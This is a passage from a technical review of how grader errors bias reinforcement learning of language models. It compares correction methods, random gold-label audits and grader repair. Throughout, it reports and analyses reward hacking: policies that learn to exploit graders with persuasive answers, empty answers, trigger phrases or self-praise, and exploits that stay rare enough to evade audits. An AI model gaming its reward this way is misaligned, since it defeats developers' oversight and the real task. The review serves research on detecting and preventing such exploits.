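Such consistent gains are unlikely to be chance, but they may not come from removing grading errors. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J, but doesn't change the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This is equivalent to training on the uncorrected rewards with a learning rate 1/J times as high and a penalty J times as strong. If J is 0.7, the learning rate is 43% higher and the penalty is 30% weaker. A developer could make both changes without measuring any error rates.

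One result fits that explanation. When El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the corrected run reached 71.0%, while a run with a perfect grader reached 65.7%. They suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. The larger updates or the weaker penalty may also have suited this model, in which case they would have helped with a perfect grader too.

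Another of their comparisons suggests how much results vary between runs. In standard GRPO, they corrected the rewards but still divided by the usual standard deviation, which by their own argument should make no difference. Compared with no correction, accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. They interpret the drop as a sign that the divisor needs correcting too. But if the two methods are mathematically the same, the drop must come from chance or implementation details. The full correction in standard GRPO gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, both smaller than the 3.7-point drop.

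### One error rate cannot restore a reversed order

Correcting feedback with one pooled error rate can restore the size of the updates but not their direction. This is enough if the error rate is constant, but not if it depends on the agent's actions.

Suppose a developer applies the same FP and J to every kind of response. The corrected rate, (q − FP)/J, rises whenever q rises, as long as J is positive. If one kind of response has the higher recorded rate, it also has the higher corrected rate. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

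corrected difference = (q₁ − q₂) / J

FP cancels out, and because J is at most 1, the difference stays the same or grows. If the recorded order was wrong, a larger difference makes the wrong answer look more decisive.

In the example of careful and persuasive answers, the pooled error rates depend on the mix of answers that the developer measured.

| | Careful | Persuasive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
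| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Recorded success rate | 0.56 | 0.68 | +0.12 |
| Corrected, rates measured when 5% of answers were persuasive | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.15 |
| Corrected, rates measured when half were persuasive | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

With the half-and-half mix, the correction gives each kind of answer the other kind's true success rate. The average is still correct, at 0.50. A pooled correction gets the average right for the mix on which the developer measured the errors, so it can look trustworthy even while it misjudges both kinds of answer.

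The same limit applies to training. Any correction that gives one value, w₁, to every accepted response and another, w₀, to every rejected one can be written as

corrected reward = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × recorded reward

The constant w₀ has no effect on the average gradient, so

∇(corrected) = (w₁ − w₀) × ∇(recorded)

The multiplier is 1/J for the backward correction and 1 for the forward correction with the weights given above, so the forward correction leaves the average gradient unchanged. In both cases the recorded gradient still contains the bias term, and training still moves towards persuasive answers. Any benefit must come from the size of the updates, their random variation or how the correction interacts with the rest of the algorithm.

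Separate error rates for each prompt would not solve this. They could change how much one prompt counts relative to another, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and those would all still get the same correction. If J is negative, however, dividing by it reverses the order of the responses. That would help with graders like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, whose J on the story questions was about −0.17 after training. But the developer would need to have measured J on the trained model's answers, because the rates from before training would have given the wrong sign.

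Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. According to the algebra, neither would stop a policy from exploiting the false positive if the correction used one pooled error rate.

### Answer keys built from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) ran the closest test in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. The wrong keys were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained, had given. The checker accepts the policy's answer when it repeats the old mistake, but rejects the right answer or a different mistake. The checker's chance of error therefore depends on which answer the policy gives.

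R. Shao and colleagues had earlier found that training on wrong keys of this kind worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, then compared these with the supposedly wrong keys. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A final inspection of 100 of these found no correct keys.

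A model trained only on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys reduced scores less, but even 10% lowered them by about 1.5 points on average. The policy's average recorded reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because it already tended to give the answers that the wrong keys rewarded.

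Zhu and Kang then made half the keys wrong and tried five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, so poor estimates cannot explain its shortfall.

Pooling error rates across questions hides the questions on which the checker is misleading. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer, so its sensitivity is zero and J cannot be positive. Suppose half of the questions have wrong keys, and the checker also accepts 30% of wrong answers on those questions but makes no mistakes on the rest. If both halves are equally hard for the policy, the pooled false-negative rate is 50%, the pooled false-positive rate is 15%, and J is 0.35. A correction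 based on those figures treats the checker as weak but useful on every question. It does not change the fact that the checker is perfect on half of the questions and actively misleading on the other half.

Zhu and Kang found similar results with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not help consistently, and with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

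These results seem to conflict with those of Lv and colleagues, whose model lost only about 4 points when they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi explain the difference by the type of error. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys favour the answers the model is already inclined to give, whereas random reversals favour no particular wrong answer.

### Separate rates for each kind of response

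A correction can restore the right order if it uses a separate error rate for each kind of response. With the true rates, the formula gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60 for careful answers and (0.68 − 0.50)/0.45 = 0.40 for persuasive ones.

The backward correction can use the same rates during training.

| | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | +1.12 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
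| Persuasive answer | +1.11 | −1.11 | 0.40 |

With the correction, an accepted answer gets about the same reward whether it is persuasive or careful, but a rejected persuasive answer is penalised far more than a rejected careful one. The grader accepts so many bad persuasive answers that the penalties on the few it rejects have to offset the rewards for the others. GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel the correction, because the correction changes the scores of persuasive and careful answers differently.

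The method needs many gold labels. Suppose the developer labels 50 good and 50 bad answers of each kind, or 200 in total, and can have the grader score an unlimited number. By the variance formula, the standard error is 3.3 points for careful answers and 9.8 points for persuasive ones, mainly because J is lower for persuasive answers. If the true gap is 20 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 40, and narrowing it to between 10 and 30 would take about 800 labels. Crayton's corrected estimate was inconclusive for the same reason.

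Labels from the same prompt add less information than the formula assumes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses to one prompt, though prompt difficulty may explain part of this. At that correlation, eight labelled responses to one prompt provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A developer would do better to label one response from each of many prompts.

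The developer also has to know which kinds of response matter. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer is long or cites a source, define 1,024 kinds, which would take 102,400 gold labels at 100 per kind. The error rate must also be roughly constant within each kind. If persuasive answers with invented citations fool the grader more often than other persuasive answers, training will favour them, and the measured rate for persuasive answers will soon be too low. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a single common word or phrase was enough to ruin training, and a developer who hadn't thought of it would have had no category for it.

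Separate error rates are therefore practical when a developer is comparing a few known options, such as two prompts or two versions of a model, but much less practical as a defence against a policy that can search among thousands of ways of answering.

### Rates measured on other responses

Gold labels are expensive, so developers want to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the results. Whether this works depends on which error rates they measure.

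The least reusable measure is the share of accepted responses that are good, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value. It depends on the share of all responses that are good, so it can change even when the grader's behaviour doesn't. For the grader that accepts 83.8% of good responses and 33.6% of bad ones, the positive predictive value is 71% if half of all responses are good, 22% if a tenth are, and 96% if nine tenths are.

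Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because they describe good and bad responses separately. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction therefore stays unbiased when the labelled responses differ from those under study, whereas some other corrections do not. But this holds only if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. When errors also depend on the agent's actions, sensitivity changes with the mix of good responses and specificity with the mix of bad ones.

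In the example, suppose the developer measures the error rates when 5% of answers are persuasive, and training later raises that share to 95%. The recorded success rate is then 67%, while the true rate is 41%. Correcting the recorded rate with the old error rates gives 72%, which is further from the truth.

Epidemiologists distinguish internal validation, which measures errors on the people under study, from external validation, which measures them on other people. El Mansouri and colleagues' method of estimating error rates is closer to external validation. They set aside 20% of the training problems and, for half of the correct answers, changed the numbers to make them wrong. AceMath-7B accepted only 2.0% of those altered answers. A policy's real mistakes may be harder to spot than a changed number, so the false-positive rate during training could be much higher. In their method, a wrong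 estimate of the error rate mostly affects the size of the updates, which limits the harm. If each kind of response had its own estimated rate, a wrong estimate could change which kind looks better.

### Shared rates in a comparison of two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a developer uses one set of error rates to compare two models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether each response was correct.

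The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures. The true lead was 0.3 points in mathematics and 4.8 in biology.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Recorded lead | Corrected, shared rates | Corrected, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
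| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges rated it well below the other. Correcting Mistral Large's verdicts with shared error rates widened Gemma 3's deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points, with an interval entirely below zero. Anyone who saw only that result would confidently conclude that the better model was much worse.

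The order-preservation problem appears here in real data, because correcting with shared rates can only divide the recorded difference by J. In all four rows, the recorded lead divided by the corrected lead is close to the judge's J on Qwen 2.5, as expected if the shared rates came from Qwen 2.5's answers. For Mistral Large in biology, for example, −12.7/−33.0 is 0.385, and J on Qwen 2.5 is 0.382.

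The intervals do not reflect the error because they cover only the random variation that comes from having a limited number of questions and gold labels. They are valid only if the judge treats both models' answers alike. This was not true in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen 2.5's, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46.

Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake, but the intervals in biology were about 100 points wide, so the results there were almost uninformative. J on Gemma 3's answers was so close to zero that dividing by it magnified every small error. Prediction-powered inference, which uses gold labels differently, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points.

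Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval before using shared rates. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out shared rates, but they can still be unsafe when the difference is near zero. Small differences in error rates matter most when the true difference between the models is also small. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction showed a clear deficit for Gemma 3 when the two models were practically tied.

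Simulations showed the same pattern. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared rates produced more bias than leaving the scores uncorrected, and their intervals contained the true difference less often. A developer needs labels from both models to find out whether shared rates are safe, which removes much of the saving from sharing rates.

We can treat a policy before and after training as two models in this sense. If we apply the same correction to both, using error rates measured before training, the corrected change in success will have the same sign as the recorded change, whether or not the policy has really improved.

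### Gold labels that share the grader's mistakes

Developers sometimes use a stronger language model instead of people to supply gold labels. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If the grader and the reference model are each wrong about 10% of responses, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18%. But if they are wrong about the same responses, they will never disagree, and the grader's measured error rate will be zero.

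Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

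Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the judge's. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

That pattern alone does not prove that the errors are action-dependent, because constant error rates also make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. In Lee and colleagues' example, the turning point is at 75%. Stronger evidence is that some judges gave an extra advantage to models from their own company. Kim and colleagues advise using gold labels to measure error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

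A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between that panel and nine independent judges. If a policy learns a kind of answer that fools the grader, such answers may fool most of the panel too, and the measured false-positive rate will not reflect the new errors.

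### Rechecking only the rejected answers

Even accurate gold labels can give the wrong error rates if the developer collects them for only some verdicts. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy after a positive screening test but not after a negative one, so they find the test's false alarms but miss many of the cases it overlooked.

In reinforcement learning, developers often do the reverse and recheck what the grader rejected. Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of their format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, use a small language model to recover such answers during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% slower.

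Rechecking only the rejected answers can't measure false positives, because every false positive is an accepted answer. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and a recheck of the 400 rejected ones finds that 154 were correct. The recheck would give the same result whether all the accepted answers were correct or 60 of them were wrong.

| | All 600 accepted answers are correct | 60 accepted answers are wrong |
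|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 154 of 754, or 20% | 154 of 694, or 22% |
| False-positive rate | 0 of 246, or 0% | 60 of 306, or 20% |

The recheck gives the same result in both cases. It leaves the false-negative rate slightly uncertain and the false-positive rate unknown. Cai and colleagues' forward correction can work with this information because it doesn't use the false-positive rate. But a developer who relies only on rechecked rejections will not notice if the policy begins to exploit the grader. As exploitation spreads, the grader also rejects fewer answers, so the developer has fewer to recheck.

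Changing the reward after a recheck can also create new false positives. The language model rechecks wrong answers that the rule rejected and may accept some of them, so the combined grader accepts at least as many wrong answers as the rule did. If the rule accepts none and the language model accepts 10% of the wrong answers it sees, the false-positive rate rises from 0% to 10%. Training can often work around false negatives, as Egashira and colleagues found, but the agent may learn to exploit false positives. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* does not report its language model's false-positive rate. They also describe a run by Huang and colleagues, with a language model as the grader, in which the recorded reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. To catch that, a developer has to check a sample of accepted answers as well as rejected ones.

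## Auditing the current policy with gold labels

Correcting each kind of response with its own error rates restores the right order, but only if the developer knows in advance which kinds matter. An audit doesn't require that knowledge, because the developer collects gold labels for a random sample of the current policy's responses and uses the gaps between those labels and the grader's scores to correct the average score.

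### Validation inside the study

Checking the true outcome in a random subset of the study's own patients is called internal validation. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* explains that external validation, which uses a separate group of patients, requires the two groups to be exchangeable. Here, that means the recorded outcome relates to the true one in the same way in both. A researcher who borrows error rates from another group has to argue that this holds, whereas a random subset is exchangeable by design because chance alone decided who was in it.

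Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, respond to a study that checked people's reports of night-shift work against employment records. They call good validation studies rare in medicine and badly needed, and argue that researchers should use them to correct for differential error. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Accounting for Misclassified Outcomes in Binary Regression Models Using Multiple Imputation*, point out that outcome misclassification is widespread but researchers rarely correct for it. Their method, which they illustrate with data from 308 participants, uses a validated subgroup to learn how true outcomes relate to recorded ones. It then fills in plausible true outcomes for everyone else several times and combines the results. If the model of that relationship is wrong, the filled-in outcomes can be wrong too.

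### The audited reward

A random audit permits a correction that needs no model of the grader's errors. Each response gets its recorded reward, with an extra term if the developer audits it:

audited reward = recorded reward + (gold label − recorded reward) / audit probability

With a 5% chance of audit, dividing each discovered error by 0.05 multiplies it by 20, so it also counts for the 19 similar errors the audit is expected to miss.

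| | Not audited (95%) | Audited (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, rejected | 0 | +20 | 1 |
| Bad, accepted | 1 | −19 | 0 |
| Bad, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This estimate is unbiased. Once the policy has written a response and the grader has scored it, the recorded reward and the gold label are fixed, and only the decision to audit is random. If the probability of an audit is c, the extra term is (gold label − recorded reward)/c with probability c and zero otherwise, so its average is gold label − recorded reward. Adding the recorded reward gives the gold label, which equals the true reward if the label is right.

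The proof doesn't depend on why the grader erred, so it covers any action-dependent error, including exploits nobody has thought of. The audit probability can depend on the prompt, the response and the grader's verdict, but it has to be above zero for every response, and the developer has to know its value for each one.

Training on the audited reward removes the bias term from the gradient. A policy's average gradient depends linearly on the rewards, so if each response's audited reward averages to its true reward, the gradient averages to ∇(true). Corrections based on one pooled error rate cannot do this because they give every accepted response the same value. The audited reward gives some accepted responses 1 and others −19, depending on the gold label.

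Statisticians use the same idea under other names. Design-based supervised learning (Egami and colleagues, 2023) is for social scientists who label documents with a language model and hand-code a random sample of them. It computes the same corrected score for each document and uses those scores in the analysis. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) corrects the average instead of each score. It takes the grader's average over a large set of responses and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overrated a small labelled set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the responses that get gold labels are chosen purely at random.

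### What an audit costs

The audited reward is right on average but noisy. Let p be the true success rate and e the share of the grader's verdicts that are wrong. The variance of one audited reward is

p(1 − p) + e(1 − c)/c

The first term is the variation between good and bad responses. The second comes from choosing at random which responses to audit, which adds noise only where the grader is wrong. At a 5% audit rate, (1 − c)/c is 19.

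In the example of careful and persuasive answers, the grader is wrong about 8% of careful answers and 32% of persuasive ones. The variances are therefore 0.24 + 19 × 0.08 = 1.76 and 0.24 + 19 × 0.32 = 6.32, which add up to 8.08. To estimate the difference between the two strategies with a standard error of 0.05, enough to distinguish a true gap of 20 points from zero, the developer needs 8.08/0.05², or about 3,230 responses per strategy, of which about 162 need gold labels. Without a grader, 192 gold labels per strategy would give the same standard error. Using the grader therefore saves about 60 gold labels across the two strategies, but it requires grading more than 6,000 responses.

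Having the grader score more responses would hardly help. Even with unlimited grader scores, the developer would need 160 gold labels per strategy, because the remaining noise comes from the grader's errors, and only gold labels can average it out.

The saving is small because the grader reduces the number of labels needed for one strategy but increases it for the other. When the developer uses only gold labels, the variance per label is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for both strategies. With the audited reward, it is close to the grader's error rate, e. The grader therefore saves labels only if e is below p(1 − p). For careful answers, where e is 8%, the grader cuts the labels needed by 63%. For persuasive answers, where e is 32%, it raises the number needed by 32%, so the developer would do better to ignore its grades on them. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a grader that errs more than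 a quarter of the time always increases the number of labels needed. Cutting that number tenfold in this example would require an error rate of about 1.3%.

Other estimators use the same labels more efficiently. The table compares them at the same 5% audit rate, using Chen and colleagues' variance formulas for the last three rows.

| Method | Gold labels per strategy |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 192 |
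| Audited reward | 162 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 138 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 107 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each strategy | 404 |

Prediction-powered inference does better than the audited reward because it divides by the number of labels collected, not the number expected. This removes the noise from batches that contain more or fewer audits than planned. The tuned version, PPI++, also gives the grader's scores less weight when they are unreliable. Here the weight is about 0.79 for careful answers and 0.47 for persuasive ones. In large samples, tuning prevents a bad grader from making the estimate worse than one based on gold labels alone.

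Chen and colleagues also prove that, for an imperfect grader with positive J, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The advantage is greatest when J is low, because only Rogan–Gladen divides by J.

### Auditing suspicious responses more often

A developer can need fewer gold labels by auditing more often where the grader is likely to be wrong. For a given number of labels, the noise is lowest when the audit probability in each group is proportional to the square root of that group's error rate. In the example, that means auditing 8.3% of accepted persuasive answers, 4.6% of rejected careful ones, 3.1% of rejected persuasive ones and 2.4% of accepted careful ones. The average number of gold labels per strategy falls from 162 to 130.

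An exploit may appear in a group that the developer thought was safe. Suppose the developer audits only 0.1% of accepted careful answers, and the policy learns an exploit that looks like a careful answer and makes up 2% of its output. The estimate is still unbiased, but each exploit the audit catches has a weight of 1,000. This group adds 0.02 × 1,000, or about 20, to the variance, compared with 8.08 for the whole example. In most batches the audit would miss the exploit, and in the rest the correction would be far too large. If the developer never audited the group, the exploit would stay in the reward permanently.

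A minimum audit rate for every group limits the damage. At 2%, the same exploit would add about 1 to the variance.

Medical researchers have also tested uneven sampling. In *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) used data on 648 people whose abdominal fat had been measured by MRI. The scans showed that insulin resistance was 27% higher for each standard deviation of fat. The researchers then pretended to have scans for only 260 people and waist measurements for everyone. They compared three ways of choosing the 260: at random, in equal numbers from each tenth of the range of waist measurements, and by taking the 130 people with the smallest waists and the 130 with the largest.

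| How they chose the 260 people | Scanned people only | Standard regression calibration |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 26% | 67% |
| Equally across the range | 20% | 60% |
| Smallest and largest waists | 18% | 59% |

Regression calibration replaces each waist measurement with the amount of fat it predicts, and assumes the error is nondifferential. That assumption probably failed, because waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which has its own link to insulin resistance. The correction did much worse than the uncorrected waist measurements, which gave 30%. Only the randomly chosen scans, analysed on their own, came close to 27%.

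In simulations with nondifferential error and scans for a tenth of the participants, sampling across the range improved efficiency by 31% on average and sampling the extremes by 36%, but both increased bias and made confidence intervals less reliable. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection, as the audited reward does, could remove the selection bias from sampling across the range. No weighting could remove it from sampling the extremes, because people with medium waists had no chance of selection.

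### Gold labels as a training signal

GRPO undoes the correction in the audited reward when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the grader accepts three responses out of eight, and an audit at the 5% rate finds that one of the three is bad. Its reward becomes −19, which raises the group's standard deviation from 0.48 to 6.4. GRPO then shrinks every advantage in that group, so groups in which an audit found an error get too little weight, and the correction is no longer right on average. Subtracting the group's average doesn't cause this problem, so a developer could use Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

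The noise is tolerable if training averages over enough steps. In a step with 128 careful and 128 persuasive answers, a developer who audits 5% would check 12.8 answers on average. The recorded reward would favour careful answers in only about 2% of such steps, while the audited reward would favour them in about 78%. Averaged over ten steps, the audited reward would favour them about 99% of the time.

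Gupta and Joshi list ten families of remedies for grading errors, but the audited reward is not among them. Several experiments have used gold labels in training in other ways, and the same algebra helps explain their results.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained policies on mathematics problems without an answer key, treating each policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. They then bought the correct answers to 20% of the problems. This is cheaper than labelling individual responses, since one correct answer is enough to grade every response to a problem. They compared choosing these problems at random with their own method, CARE. It trains small classifiers to predict where the most common answer is wrong and where correcting it would change the advantages most. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

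| Policy | No correct answers | 20%, random | 20%, chosen by CARE | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Random purchases did not help at all, but that comparison did not test the audited reward. The correct answers replaced the policy's own on a fifth of the problems and left the rest unchanged, which on average removes only a fifth of the bias. The audited reward would multiply each correction by five to account for the unchecked problems. When Wang and colleagues dropped the unchecked problems and trained only on the random fifth, the policies did better than when they trained on everything. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a bad enough grader is worse than none.

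CARE also drops problems where its classifiers rate the policy's answer as unreliable but predict little benefit from a correction, so better selection is not the only reason for its gains. Selection does matter, since results got worse when the researchers chose at random among the problems rated unreliable. But CARE never gets gold labels for the problems it rates most reliable, so its labels would miss any mistake the policy learned that the classifiers rated as reliable. CARE uses gold labels for training, and a developer who also wants to know the grader's error rate needs a separate random sample.

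Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed grader and a perfect one. When the flaw normally caused a plateau, as with accepting near misses, using the perfect grader on one step in 10 let the policy keep improving. When the flaw normally caused a collapse, using the perfect grader on one step in 10 only slowed it, but using it on one step in two prevented the collapse.

If the perfect grader scores a share f of the steps, the average gradient is ∇(true) + (1 − f)∇(bias), so alternation weakens the bias without removing it. In the example of careful and persuasive answers, persuasive ones would still score about 9 points higher on average if the perfect grader scored one step in 10. If it scored one step in two, careful answers would score 4 points higher. The order changes when the perfect grader scores three steps in eight.

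Even when alternation worked, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, and the flawed grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then gave every response full marks, whether right or wrong, so the steps that used it gave the policy no learning signal, and all further progress came from the perfect grader. A developer who saw only the rising true reward might wrongly conclude that the flawed grader had become safe to use alone.

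### Old audits and rare exploits

An audit's results apply only to the policy that wrote the audited responses. In the example, an audit done when 5% of answers are persuasive shows that the grader underrates the average answer by about 2 points. If the developer still adds those 2 points once 95% of answers are persuasive, the estimated success rate is 70%, which is 29 points too high. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report error rates measured on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, though a developer who wants to intervene in time needs to audit throughout training.

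Pooling audits from several recent steps gives more labels, but the older ones come from earlier versions of the policy. If an exploit doubles in frequency every 10 steps, its average frequency over the last 10 steps is about 72% of its current frequency.

New exploits are also easy to miss while they are rare. Suppose an exploit begins at 0.1% of outputs and doubles every 10 steps. The policy writes 256 responses per step, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, and the developer audits 5% of them, or 12.8 per step on average. The expected number of audited exploits is 12.8 × 0.001 = 0.0128 at the first step and grows by about 7% per step. The chance of having sampled at least one reaches 95% at about step 41, when the exploit makes up 1.7% of outputs. By then the expected total is about 3, so the chance of having sampled none is about e⁻³, or 5%.

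By then the policy has produced about 60 exploits, and nearly all of them have earned full reward. If the audit rate were cut to 1%, the chance of having sampled the exploit would still reach 95% by about step 64, but the exploit would then make up 8.4% of outputs. If the exploit stayed at 0.1% of outputs, the chance would take about 234 steps to reach 95% at the original audit rate.

Sampling an exploit is also easier than recognising it. Over those first 41 steps, the developer would have labelled about 540 responses. If the grader errs on 10% of ordinary responses, about three exploits would be hidden among 54 other mistakes. The developer has to read the errors and look for a pattern, because three exploits would barely change the error count. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the study that added known biases to a rubric grader,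 includes an auditing agent that examined training runs without seeing the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. Those biases involved simple features of the text, such as self-praise, so they may be easier to spot than an invented citation.

### Repairing the grader

A developer can also use the errors found in an audit to retrain the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe the clearest test, in which Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a language model judge that could only accept or reject answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The policy settled on these within about 170 steps.

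Li, Wu and Liu searched for short pieces of text that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when they repeated the search against the retrained judges, they found new text that produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. Retraining had removed the known exploits but had not made the judge generally robust. The test also covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

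*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more targeted repair, which keeps the original reward function and adds a correction term learned from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The method keeps the correction near zero where the original function already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. That suits exploitable false positives, where the problem is a bad action with too high a score. The comparisons include behaviour from a reference policy, such as an earlier version, because pairs drawn only from a policy that has learned the exploit may contain no good behaviour to prefer.

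Software tests are easier to repair because each gap belongs to a particular problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of Python problems with weak tests, Zhang checked 16 programs per problem before training and could predict from them which problems would reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false positives.

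Repairing the grader can reduce the number of gold labels needed for auditing. If retraining cut the false-positive rate on persuasive answers from 50% to 10%, the developer in the example would need about 70 gold labels per strategy instead of 162. The audits would still correct any errors that retraining missed or introduced. But the grader has to score each response before it is trained on that response's gold label. Otherwise, it can memorise the labels and appear more accurate on audited responses than on the rest.

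Updating a grader on the policy's current outputs counts as an audit only if new information comes in. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a reward model during training without any gold labels. Their method, SAVE, estimates the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. It treats responses that score clearly above the average as good examples and those clearly below it as bad ones, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with it also did better on two tests of general helpfulness, and the win rate on one of them, Arena-Hard, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

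This may help when the reward model is mostly right and needs training on new kinds of response. But if it overrates persuasive answers, SAVE will use them as good examples and strengthen the error. The benchmarks could fail to detect this, since their fixed responses may not include the ones the policy has learned to exploit.

### When the gold labeller is fooled

The proof assumes that the gold label is right. If it is wrong, the audited reward still averages to it, so the gradient becomes ∇(true) + ∇(gold labeller's bias). The labeller can still make some errors. In the example, if its only mistake is to accept some bad persuasive answers, careful answers score higher until it accepts more than a third of those bad answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers on the story questions, so they would not have been good enough to supply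 gold labels.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that got higher scores from the gold labeller than its answers deserved, even though it never trained on those scores. The gold labeller was a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores and used them to grade the policy. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the gold labeller's written reasoning.

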